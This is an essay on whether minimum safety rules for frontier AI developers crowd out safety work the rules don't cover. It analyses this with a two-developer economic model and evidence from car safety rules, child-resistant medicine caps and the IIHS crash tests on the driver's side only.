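# Minimum safety rules for AI and the safety work they leave uncovered

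## The claim and a worked example

A minimum safety standard, or floor, is a level of safety work or performance that a rule requires of every firm in an industry. For example, car makers must fit seat belts, and nuclear operators must train their control-room staff. Since 2025, governments have begun to write floors for artificial intelligence too. The AI floors apply mostly to frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

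The case for a minimum safety rule, or floor, begins with competition. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer who holds a model back for more testing may lose market share to one who doesn't. Making the tests compulsory for every developer removes that disadvantage. But a rule can name only some of what makes AI safe. The kinds of safety work that it names and checks are its covered dimensions. Everything else that affects safety is uncovered, including business choices such as how fast to build the next model. The worry is that developers who can no longer get ahead by skipping the covered work will skimp on the uncovered work instead, and that they will think meeting the rule is enough.

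*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes a law that illustrates the split. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only over those four. A company could therefore pass every test even if it had cut its work on preventing chatbots from manipulating lonely users. Amodei also recalls that in 2023 and 2024 a law written too early risked imposing "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missing the dangers that mattered most.

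### Three mechanisms

The worry bundles together three mechanisms that need different evidence.

Effort substitution means moving money, staff or time from safety work that a rule doesn't cover to work that it does, only because the covered work is compulsory or measured. This can happen without anyone becoming complacent. Suppose a company has a safety team of forty, and complying with a new rule takes up fifteen of them. The work those fifteen were doing before then stops.

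Compliance as a ceiling concerns the covered work itself. Firms that would have done more than the rule asks settle at the legal minimum, perhaps because customers and courts now ask only whether a firm complied. (Lawyers use "ceiling" for something else, a federal law that forbids stricter state laws.)

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has made each risky act less dangerous. The textbook case is a driver who gets better brakes and follows the car ahead more closely. An AI developer with strong safeguards against misuse might likewise release a model sooner, or to more people.

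Risk compensation and substitution can occur separately. A rule that requires only paperwork protects nobody, so it gives developers no reason for risk compensation unless they mistake the paperwork for protection. It could still cause plenty of substitution, since the paperwork takes up people's time.

Competition for recruits, however, could keep firms well above a legal minimum if its effect is strong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down about it, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. This effect seems to be slow. Meta published its own safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, according to *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong that argues for combining competition with a higher minimum.

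### Why bind every developer

A uniform rule helps most if developers cut corners in response to each other, and a little experimental evidence suggests that people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

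The two researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful and that a person's taste for risk would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held up. Players facing a 90 percent maximum chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 percent. In an analysis the pair had not planned in advance, the opponent's behaviour did predict unsafe play. Among 338 participants, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply to about 1.8 times their baseline in the fullest regression. Falling behind also made unsafe play more likely, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions. The participants were individuals playing a stylised game, and the finding needs a planned replication. Still, if people cut corners because their rivals do, a rule that stops the rivals would remove that trigger.

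Early formal models of an AI race treated safety as one thing, so they could not capture the worry about uncovered work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team pick a single level of precaution, and found that more teams and more enmity between them usually raise the danger. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) allowed only a choice between safe and unsafe work, and found that in a short race regulation improves welfare only in a middle band of risk. When unsafe work goes one and a half times as fast as safe work, that band is a 33 to 78 percent chance of a setback.

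### Paying for what can be measured

The economic analysis of the uncovered safety work comes from a theory of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should reward a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is teaching, where test scores show how well pupils have learned basic skills but show much less about their curiosity or clear thinking. If teachers are paid by the scores, they will spend more time on basic skills and take some of that time from the rest of their teaching.

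How much comes out depends on how the tasks interact. The best rate of pay for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much an extra hour on one task raises the cost to the worker of an extra hour on the other. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ has a plain meaning: it is how much unmeasured effort the employer loses for each unit of measured effort gained. When the tasks compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less for the measured one. When doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the case for rewarding the measured task gets stronger.

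Holmstrom and Milgrom also give an extreme case. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care goes into it. If the job is worthless without any care, the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead the builder to put every hour into finishing on time and none into care. The proof assumes that the builder will do some decent work without a bonus and that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Real jobs rarely fit these assumptions exactly.

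A safety rule differs from a wage because the government pays the developer nothing, and the penalty for falling below the minimum stops mattering once the developer meets it. The developer also has a third use for its staff, speeding up development, which the market rewards well. So it helps to include speed explicitly in the example.

### Two developers with ten units each

Two developers each have 10 units of staff and computing power. Each divides them among covered safety *a*, uncovered safety *b* and speed *s*, and receives

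24 × (its share of total speed) + 2 ln *a* + 2 ln *b*

The 24 is the race's prize, which the developers split in proportion to their speed. The logarithms represent a developer's reasons to care about safety without a rule, such as reputation, lawsuits or conscience. They make each extra unit of safety worth less than the one before, about 2/*a* for *a* and 2/*b* for *b*.

Now take the value of speed. If the rival's speed is *s′*, one more unit of speed brings in 24*s′*/(*s* + *s′*)². The two developers are identical, so they end up equally fast, and the expression shrinks to 24*s*/4*s*², or 6/*s*. A developer stops rearranging its units when the last one is worth the same in all three uses:

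6/*s* = 2/*a* = 2/*b*

Each kind of safety therefore gets a third as much as speed. With 10 units in all, *s* = 6 and *a* = *b* = 2.

A rule then requires *a* to be at least 4. Both developers would prefer less, so both do exactly 4 and have 6 units left. They still balance the other two uses so that 6/*s* = 2/*b*. This makes *b* a third of *s*, so the 6 units divide into *s* = 4.5 and *b* = 1.5.

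Total safety has risen from 4 to 5.5, and uncovered safety has fallen by a quarter. Of the 2 extra units of covered work, 1.5 came from speed and only 0.5 from *b*. The rise in total safety depends on the developer being free to take units from speed. If a company fixed its safety budget at 4 units and told the safety team to comply within it, nothing would be left for *b*, and total safety would not rise.

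The rule raises each developer's own payoff from 14.8 to 15.6. Both slow down equally, so each still gets half the prize, and each now has more safety. If the rule binds only one developer, solving the same conditions gives that developer 43 percent of the prize and a payoff of 13.9, while its unbound rival gets a payoff of 16.5. A developer could therefore sensibly oppose a rule that applied only to itself and lobby for the same rule on everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a real-world version of this argument, that if developers slow down together, they can do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

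### Sum or weakest link

Whether the rule has made anyone safer depends on how the two kinds of safety combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished public goods by how people's contributions combine. Sometimes the amount everyone enjoys is the sum of the contributions, and sometimes it is the smallest of them, the weakest link. Different kinds of safety work inside one company can also combine in either of these ways.

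If safety is the sum of the two kinds, the rule helps, because the total rises from 4 to 5.5. The rule hurts if safety is only as high as the weaker kind (the weakest-link case), which falls from 2 to 1.5. Multiplying the two is an intermediate case, and there the rule raises the score from 4 to 6. With these numbers, the rule does harm only if safety is fairly close to the weakest-link case.

In AI safety, some protections back each other up, while others guard against separate routes to harm. Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth, in which several independent layers guard against the same harm and one layer can make up for holes in another. They compare it to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each sometimes fail but work well together. Extra effort on any layer is useful in such cases, even if another layer gets slightly weaker. It doesn't make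 up for neglecting uncovered work that guards against a separate route to harm. Suppose a developer tests thoroughly for dangerous biological knowledge and trains its model to refuse such questions, but guards the model file badly. A thief who copies the file can remove the refusals, and the testing will have been for nothing. Similarly, a good record on cyberattacks doesn't make up for a model that escapes its developer's control.

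### Changing the assumptions

The example so far assumes that developers care about *b* as much after the rule as before, but they may care less. If the rule halves the weight on uncovered safety, from 2 to 1, the balance becomes 6/*s* = 1/*b*. Uncovered safety is then a sixth of speed, so the 6 free units divide into *s* = 5.14 and *b* = 0.86. Total safety is 4.86, still above the 4 that developers managed without a rule. But the slowdown is about two-fifths smaller than it was with the weight unchanged, and uncovered safety is less than half its level without a rule. The weight could fall through risk compensation, if strong covered safeguards made a lapse in *b* seem less dangerous, or because being certified made developers complacent.

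Work on *a* may also make *b* cheaper, as when engineers build software for a compulsory test and then reuse it for tests that no rule requires. In Holmstrom and Milgrom, this is the case where C₁₂ is negative. With the payoffs above, a developer under the rule spends 1.5 units on *b* whatever its price. So if the price of *b* falls by more than a quarter, uncovered safety is higher than before the rule, and at half price it reaches 3.

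Showing how compliance can become a ceiling requires a more careful pair of developers, because the original pair started below the floor and couldn't drop to it. The new pair gives covered safety a weight of 6 instead of 2. Without any rule, they choose *a* = 4.29, *b* = 1.43 and *s* = 4.29, so a floor of 4 shouldn't affect them. But if customers and courts stop giving credit for anything above the legal minimum, both drop to *a* = 4 and end up with *b* = 1.5 and *s* = 4.5, the same values the original pair reached under the rule. Total safety falls from 5.71 to 5.5. The loss is small because this pair started just above the floor, and a leader far above it could fall further.

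A rule that limits speed avoids the distortion. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage an unmeasurable task by restricting whatever competes with it. If the rule caps speed at 4.5 and requires nothing else, the developers divide the remaining 5.5 units evenly between the two kinds of safety.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *s* | Total safety | Weaker kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
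| Rule: *a* at least 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Same rule, less worry about *b* | 4 | 0.86 | 5.14 | 4.86 | 0.86 |
| Same rule, *b* at half price | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Speed cap of 4.5 instead | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.75 |

The cap does well partly because the example assumes that a regulator can measure speed and that the public loses nothing from going slower, and neither assumption is obviously true for AI.

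A minimum safety rule can also backfire when two companies share the safety work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for some use, such as medicine. In a simple example using their formulas, each unit of final safety brings in 4 of revenue, the two firms share the revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2, and earns 3. If a rule requires only the specialist to deliver final safety of at least 1.8, the developer can stop its own safety work, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The developer's earnings rise to 3.6, while the specialist's fall to 0.36, which is still better than quitting. The rule has lowered final safety from 2 to 1.8.

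This is closer to free-riding than to risk compensation in the strict sense, but in both cases one safeguard leads somebody to drop another. A rule can fix the problem by requiring 1.1 units from the developer and 2.3 in the finished product. Safety then rises to 2.3, and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device because each firm can now count on the other's effort.

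### What would count as evidence

If effort substitution occurs, a firm's covered work should rise and its uncovered work should fall after a rule is introduced. The drop should be largest in firms that started furthest below the floor, since they had to shift the most effort, and absent in firms that the rule exempts. If uncovered work holds steady or improves, the mechanism is weak or the two kinds of work help each other. Researchers need to measure the level of uncovered work, because its share of the budget can mislead. In the example, *b* falls from half of all safety work to 27 percent, but its share would have fallen to a third even if its level had stayed the same. Levels are hard to measure because people seldom keep good records of work that no rule requires.

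The best test of the claim that firms treat compliance as a ceiling is how firms already above the minimum behave. The claim gains support if they drift down towards the minimum and loses support if they stay well above it for years. A cluster of firms at the minimum is weak evidence, because the rule would produce one by raising the firms below it, even if no firm above it came down. Some firms stay above the minimum only so that one bad month doesn't put them in breach, and their margin will shrink as their control over the work improves.

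Researchers can look for risk compensation in people's behaviour and in the amount of harm that occurs. Engineers can often estimate how much a safeguard should reduce harm if people's behaviour stays the same. If harm falls by about that much, there was little compensation. If it falls by less, people may have offset part of the benefit by going faster or taking less care, but the engineers may also have overestimated the safeguard, so researchers need to observe the riskier behaviour directly. The best test separates the effect of having a safeguard from the effect of believing one is in place. If people are compensating, they should take more risks when they wrongly believe they have a safeguard, and act no differently when they have one without knowing it. For example, a developer that speeds up after receiving a certificate for work it finished years earlier would be showing complacency,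 because the certificate did not make its models any safer.

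## Car safety rules and how drivers responded

In the mid and late 1960s, the US government began to require safety features in new cars. According to Econlib, an economics website, they included seat belts for all occupants, a padded instrument panel, a windscreen that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these features. That estimate assumed that people would drive the new cars as they had driven the old ones.

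Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted the assumption. In a 1975 article, "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation", he supposed that drivers have a "demand for risk", because driving dangerously gets them where they are going sooner. When a car protects its occupants better, a crash costs the driver less, so the driver can afford to go faster. The belt saves some people inside the car, but pedestrians have no belt and now face faster traffic. (Car makers can respond to a rule too, by designing for the tests their cars must pass, but Peltzman's argument was about drivers.)

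### Peltzman's projection

To test the idea, Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted equations to annual US figures for 1947 to 1965, relating death rates to factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young people in the population. He then used the equations and later values of those factors to project deaths for the years after the rules arrived, and compared the projection with actual deaths.

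The two totals were about equal. Somewhat fewer car occupants had died than the equations projected, but there were more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset virtually all of the benefit. The result he put forward "most confidently" was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He was more guarded about drivers' behaviour. In his booklet *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (December 1975), he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

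The projection is the weak point, because anything that changed road deaths after 1965 and was missing from the equations shows up as an effect of the rules. If 120 people would have died without the rules for every 100 who did die, but the equations project only 100, the rules appear to have had no effect, even though they worked as well as the engineers expected.

Critics soon challenged Peltzman's equations. Joksch, in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, rebuilt them and found them too unstable to predict anything. Some of the explanatory variables were correlated with each other, and important factors were missing. For important factors, Peltzman's results from comparing different places at one time also disagreed with the results over time. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman had grouped deaths.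 For example, a boom in motorcycling would add deaths outside cars even if car drivers were as careful as before. When Robertson accounted for motorcycles and dropped some of Peltzman's indirect measures, the same kind of model showed that the rules had reduced deaths and had left pedestrian deaths unchanged. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran the basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

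These objections don't rule out Peltzman's hypothesis about drivers, but they remove most of the reason to believe his estimate of the size of the effect.

### Anti-lock brakes

Researchers in Munich tested anti-lock brakes on taxis in a randomised trial, which avoids the need for a projection. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car usually stops sooner and the driver can still steer. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to cabs with or without these brakes. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

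The cabs with the better brakes had about as many accidents as the others. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in some conditions. This is the best evidence for a large offset, because random assignment kept reckless drivers from choosing the safer cabs. But the drivers were professionals in one city who spent their working days in these cars.

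Ordinary American drivers seem to have reacted much less. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of passing cars in Ohio with a laser gun and filmed their number plates to look up each car's brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was never statistically significant. In another experiment for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), people drove instrumented cars for a month with anti-lock brakes and a month without. The type of brake made no significant difference to how they drove.

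Mazzae and colleagues cite an analysis in which cars with anti-lock brakes had 24 percent fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28 percent more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. These figures looked at first like compensation, but if drivers weren't going faster, something else must explain the increase. One suspicion was that drivers who could now steer while braking hard were swerving off the road. Tests on tracks and in a simulator, however, produced few such departures. In newer crash data, the brakes seemed to help prevent cars from running off the road.

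The benefit of a safety feature can be offset even when drivers don't change how they drive. In crash records from five US states, anti-lock brakes reduced the risk of hitting the car ahead on a wet road by 32 percent but raised the risk of being hit from behind by 30 percent. Rear impacts rose because a car that stops sooner gives the car behind less room to stop.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat belt laws allow a cleaner test of Peltzman's idea because American states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They had data on belt use, mostly from observers at junctions, so they could separate a law's effect on belt use from the effect of belt use on deaths. Primary enforcement laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised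 use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement laws, which let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, raised it by about 11.

Cohen and Einav looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts can't protect these people, so if more of them die when more drivers buckle up, drivers have probably become less careful. Their results depended heavily on the method. The table gives the approximate change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by a tenth.

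| Method | Car occupants | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison across states and years | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Allowing for lasting differences between states | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Also using only the changes in belt use that the laws caused | −1.3% | −0.4% (not significant) |

In the simple comparison, wearing belts appears to increase deaths both inside and outside cars, probably because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. The second method accounts for a state's permanent dangers, such as its weather. The third also accounts for dangers that change over time, since the date a legislature passed a belt law probably had little to do with that year's deaths. Cohen and Einav suspect that some earlier papers, including Garbacz's later ones, supported compensation only because they hadn't accounted for these dangers.

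A real effect can produce a result that isn't statistically significant, so these data still allow for some offset. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 people outside cars died each year. A one-tenth rise in belt use would save roughly 470 occupants. At the top of the 95 percent range for people outside cars, it would also cause about 100 deaths among them, about a fifth of the number saved.

One of Cohen and Einav's results does suggest compensation. When they related deaths directly to the laws, primary enforcement was associated with about 9 percent more deaths outside cars in one version of the analysis. The effect disappeared in another, and they did not explain it. If the increase were real and applied to the national totals, the extra deaths would again offset about a fifth of the occupant lives saved.

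Drivers might also have compensated in ways that killed more people inside cars. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government's figure was 5,536. They attribute the gap to the government's measure of belt use, which came from people in fatal crashes. Compensation could still explain some of the gap, and their method can't separate the two explanations for deaths inside the car.

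The main result has held up. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the original estimates, extended the data to 2019 and used a newer method that allows a law's effect to vary between states and over time. In the updated estimate listed in FORRT's atlas of replications, primary enforcement is associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among car occupants.

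### Medicine caps

Medicine bottles are the closest parallel here to the worry about uncovered safety work. From 1972, US rules required caps that young children can't easily open on aspirin and some other drugs. In 1984, the economist Kip Viscusi compared child poisonings with their earlier trend and found no significant drop for aspirin. Poisonings from painkillers as a group were rising faster than the earlier trend. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1985) extended the work to other products and suggested that the caps had given parents a false sense of security. It suggested that some parents left the caps off, and that parents became less careful with related products that had no safety caps, so poisonings from those products increased.

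If that's right, a rule can do harm beyond what it covers even when nobody moves any money or staff. But Viscusi warned that he couldn't separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behaviour in the 1970s. For example, a switch from aspirin to other painkillers would also have raised poisonings from those painkillers.

Other evidence on the caps is much more favourable. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compared poisonings before the rule with those two to three years after it, and estimated that the packaging had cut cases involving baby aspirin by 45 to 55 percent. A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of the caps if poisonings were already falling. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission partly allowed for this in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* by adjusting for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for how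 much of each product people used. It still estimated that the packaging had saved about 700 children.

CNN (2020) reported on a study of 4,496 calls to poison centres in three states. More than half of the under-fives poisoned by prescription pills had got them after an adult took the pills out of their protective container. The adults' main reason was convenience, which is different from taking less care because the packaging makes them feel safer. A cap that was easier to use would stop adults from removing pills for convenience, but it might lead those who feel safer to take even less care.

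### When people compensate most

The evidence is now strongly against a full offset as a general rule. Belt laws save lives, and any extra harm drivers have caused to other people seems to have offset little of that benefit. A partial offset remains plausible for some measures and some people, and the Munich taxis show that it can be large. Three conditions help to explain why the offset varies.

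Drivers have to notice a protection before they respond to it. In an NHTSA telephone survey, many drivers didn't know what anti-lock brakes did or whether their own car had them. On a closed course, people who had been told the benefits of the brakes and had practised using them drove faster and braked later than a control group in ordinary cars. Munich cab drivers would have been more like the people who had practised.

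Drivers also have to gain from taking more risk. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, assumes that drivers trade safety against travel time, and time is worth more to a driver who can use it to pick up another fare. The extra risk must also be able to undo the protection. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes and colleagues let people in a driving simulation offset a change in danger by driving differently, and on some kinds of driving behaviour the participants more than offset it.

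The third condition is that someone other than the driver bears part of the harm. Suppose a crash does 100 units of harm to the driver and 100 to a pedestrian, and a seat belt halves the harm to the driver. Suppose also that drivers respond strongly, doubling their crash risk whenever the harm per crash that they care about halves. A driver who ignores pedestrians crashes twice as often. The driver's own expected harm stays the same, the pedestrian's doubles, and the total rises by half. For a driver who cares equally about both, the harm per crash falls only from 200 to 150, so the risk rises by a third and total expected harm doesn't change. If the response is a quarter as strong, even a driver who ignores pedestrians raises the risk by only 19 percent, and total expected harm falls by 11 percent. The evidence on seat belts fits a weak response better.

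### A developer as the driver

An AI developer is much more likely than a car owner to notice its safeguards, since it builds and tests them. It also has more to gain from speed, because arriving first in a race may be worth a great deal, while a commuter saves a few minutes. In both respects, a developer resembles the Munich cab drivers more than the Ohio motorists. But a driver can go faster by pressing the pedal, whereas making one model safer doesn't let a developer short of chips or engineers train the next one any sooner. The developer has more freedom over when to release a finished model and to how many people. Car studies can't settle whether AI developers do speed up when safety improves.

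The third condition holds only in part. A seat belt changes driving because it protects the driver, but most of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on the public. A safeguard that protects only the public gives a purely selfish developer no reason to take more risk, because its expected losses haven't changed. A developer that cares about the public, or expects to pay for the damage, has more reason to respond to the safeguard by taking more risk.

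An AI safeguard is therefore most like a seat belt when it prevents incidents that would hurt the developer, such as a chatbot scandal that drives away customers, but does little about harms that would fall mainly on other people. If such a safeguard leads the developer to release models sooner, the public takes on more of the remaining risk. A minimum standard that starts with the harms most likely to end in a lawsuit could have this effect.

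## Crash tests that hit only the driver's side

Car makers respond to safety measures too, and they know in advance exactly how testers will crash their cars. Some of the strictest tests in the United States come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit organisation funded by car insurers. It crashes new models and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The IIHS has no legal power, so makers are free to ignore its ratings, but the ratings influence buyers. The best models win a Top Safety Pick award or the higher Top Safety Pick+.

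In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced the small overlap test. At 40 mph, only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier, much as if the corner had hit a tree. Most cars absorbed a frontal crash with structures in the middle half of the front end. The barrier misses those structures, so the force goes into the front wheel and suspension and can push the wheel back into the driver's footwell.

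IIHS designed this test because carmakers had already learned to pass the older ones. Its 2009 study of cars with good frontal ratings found that small overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed people in the front seats. According to MotorwayAmerica's *Most luxury cars tested fail new 'overlap frontal crash' tests* (2012), only 3 of the first 11 cars earned a good or acceptable rating. The Volvo S60 had the strongest structure. Volvo had been running similar crash tests since the late 1980s, more than two decades before anyone outside the industry rated cars on them.

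The result seems to have helped Volvo's sales. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, reported that S60 sales at 158 dealerships were 41 percent higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before. But the week before was slow, and the rise was about 16 percent compared with the week before that.

By mid-2016, 13 other makers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. The changes also protected drivers in real crashes. According to IIHS (2025), a driver in a car rated good is 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash of any kind than a driver in a car rated poor.

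### Moving the barrier to the other side

IIHS engineers noticed that some of the improved cars had extra structure only on the driver's side. Mays asked the major makers about this for *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. Honda said its cars protected both sides equally. Toyota declined to comment because the information was proprietary, and General Motors, Nissan and Ford did not respond.

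The engineers then ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one earned a good rating on that side. The table gives the results from IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). "Intrusion" is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Difference from the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
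| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost none in structure, but a dummy's head slid between the front airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion, though the sides looked alike |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; a door pillar tore off |
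| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion, though the sides looked alike |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

The engineers could see different structures on the two sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue once they removed the bumper covers. They suspected that the Forester and the CX-5 had stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side, which would not be visible.

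Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. Equal reinforcement would have prevented only a fraction of these deaths, because the figure covers all frontal crashes and cars of every age. If about a quarter of the deaths occurred in small overlap crashes, as in the 2009 study, that would be about 400, and many of the cars involved probably had no reinforcement on either side.

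A spot check with an older test suggests that makers were designing for the tests. In the moderate overlap test, 40 percent of the car's width hits the barrier. The engineers ran it on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Mueller explained that many models also sell in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the moderate overlap crash on that side. No other organisation ran the small overlap test. So the RAV4 protected its right-hand occupant well in the moderate overlap crash but badly in the small overlap crash, which nobody had been testing on that side. The comparison isn't perfect, because a moderate overlap crash is easier for any car to withstand.

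### Neglected, but probably not weakened

The evidence suggests that makers produced this gap by adding protection only for drivers, not by taking it away from passengers. Before Toyota reinforced the RAV4, the 2013 model rated poor on the driver's side too, according to Cars.com's *2013 Toyota RAV4 Poor in Small Overlap Test*. The passenger's side of the 2015 model was therefore about as bad as the driver's side had been in 2013. Toyota also reinforced the driver's side of the Sienna minivan in later model years but not the passenger's side, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front*.

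In the terms of the two-developer example, *a* rose and *b* stayed the same. This is milder than effort substitution, in which *b* falls. Passengers were worse off only compared with how they would have fared under a test of both sides. But nobody has published the makers' engineering budgets, so the makers may have responded to the test by moving staff away from safety work that wouldn't show up in any crash rating.

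The same thing happened between versions of one model. Ford added structure to the crew cab version of its 2015 F-150 pickup but not to the extended cab, and IIHS rated the crew cab good and the extended cab marginal. David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, said this shortchanged buyers who assumed that both versions offered the same protection. Ford replied that the crew cab accounted for 83 percent of retail sales and that the other versions would get the changes for 2016 (Autoblog, 2015).

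### Three innocent explanations

Cars are not symmetrical. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell, and the passenger's footwell has no such bracing. This asymmetry could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, as could ordinary variation between crashes. It can't explain 13 extra inches of intrusion, or reinforcement that a maker fitted on only one side.

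Redesign cycles explain more. A maker whose car predated the test could strengthen one side sooner than both, and IIHS had encouraged makers to do that as a short-term fix. Toyota gave this reason in Meier's *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* (2016), and said it had strengthened both sides of cars on its new platform, starting with the 2016 Prius. It did so before IIHS had committed to rating the passenger's side. The Tucson, the newest design among the seven SUVs, also did best. But a short-term fix can last for years, as it did in the Sienna, which kept its unreinforced passenger's side through the 2020 model year. When IIHS crashed a 2018 Sienna, the structure on that side moved inward by as much as 20 inches.

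Every car on the road has a driver, but many have no passenger. Front-seat passengers accounted for about 17 percent of vehicle-occupant deaths in 2013. That is a good reason to protect the driver first, but a weaker reason to delay protecting the passenger, since the necessary changes weren't drastic. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Design Strategies for Improved Small Overlap Crashworthiness Performance*, found that carmakers had reduced intrusion with only a modest increase in weight.

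These explanations are consistent with automakers designing for the test. They had limited time before the next redesign and spent it on the driver's side, which IIHS tested.

### The passenger's side joins the test

IIHS published its first official passenger-side ratings in October 2017. Of 13 midsize cars, 10 were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars*. None was rated marginal or poor for structure, and airbags were now the main weakness. "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," Mueller said. The improvement since 2016 looks larger than it was because the earlier group consisted of small SUVs.

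For its 2018 awards, IIHS required at least an acceptable passenger-side rating for Top Safety Pick+ and tightened its headlight rules. Siu (2017), in *IIHS Introduces New Criteria for 2018 Top Safety Pick Award*, counted 15 models that qualified at first. By the following autumn, 34 did. The 2019 award required a good passenger-side rating, and 30 models met that standard immediately, according to IIHS's *Challenge accepted* (2018). The redesigned 2019 RAV4 earned a good rating on the passenger side, where its predecessor had done worst.

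Some makers were slower to reinforce the passenger's side. Ford had reinforced only the driver's side of its Escape SUV for the 2017 model year, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). In the crash tests, a door pillar moved inward 10 inches on the passenger's side and 5 on the driver's. Of the first 11 pickups that IIHS rated on the passenger's side, five were marginal and one was poor, according to Automotive World's *Most pickups need better passenger side protection*.

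IIHS now gives each car a single rating, equal to the lower of its driver-side and passenger-side ratings. This is the weakest-link rule from Hirshleifer's work on public goods, so a maker can't raise the rating by further strengthening the better side.

### Then the back seat

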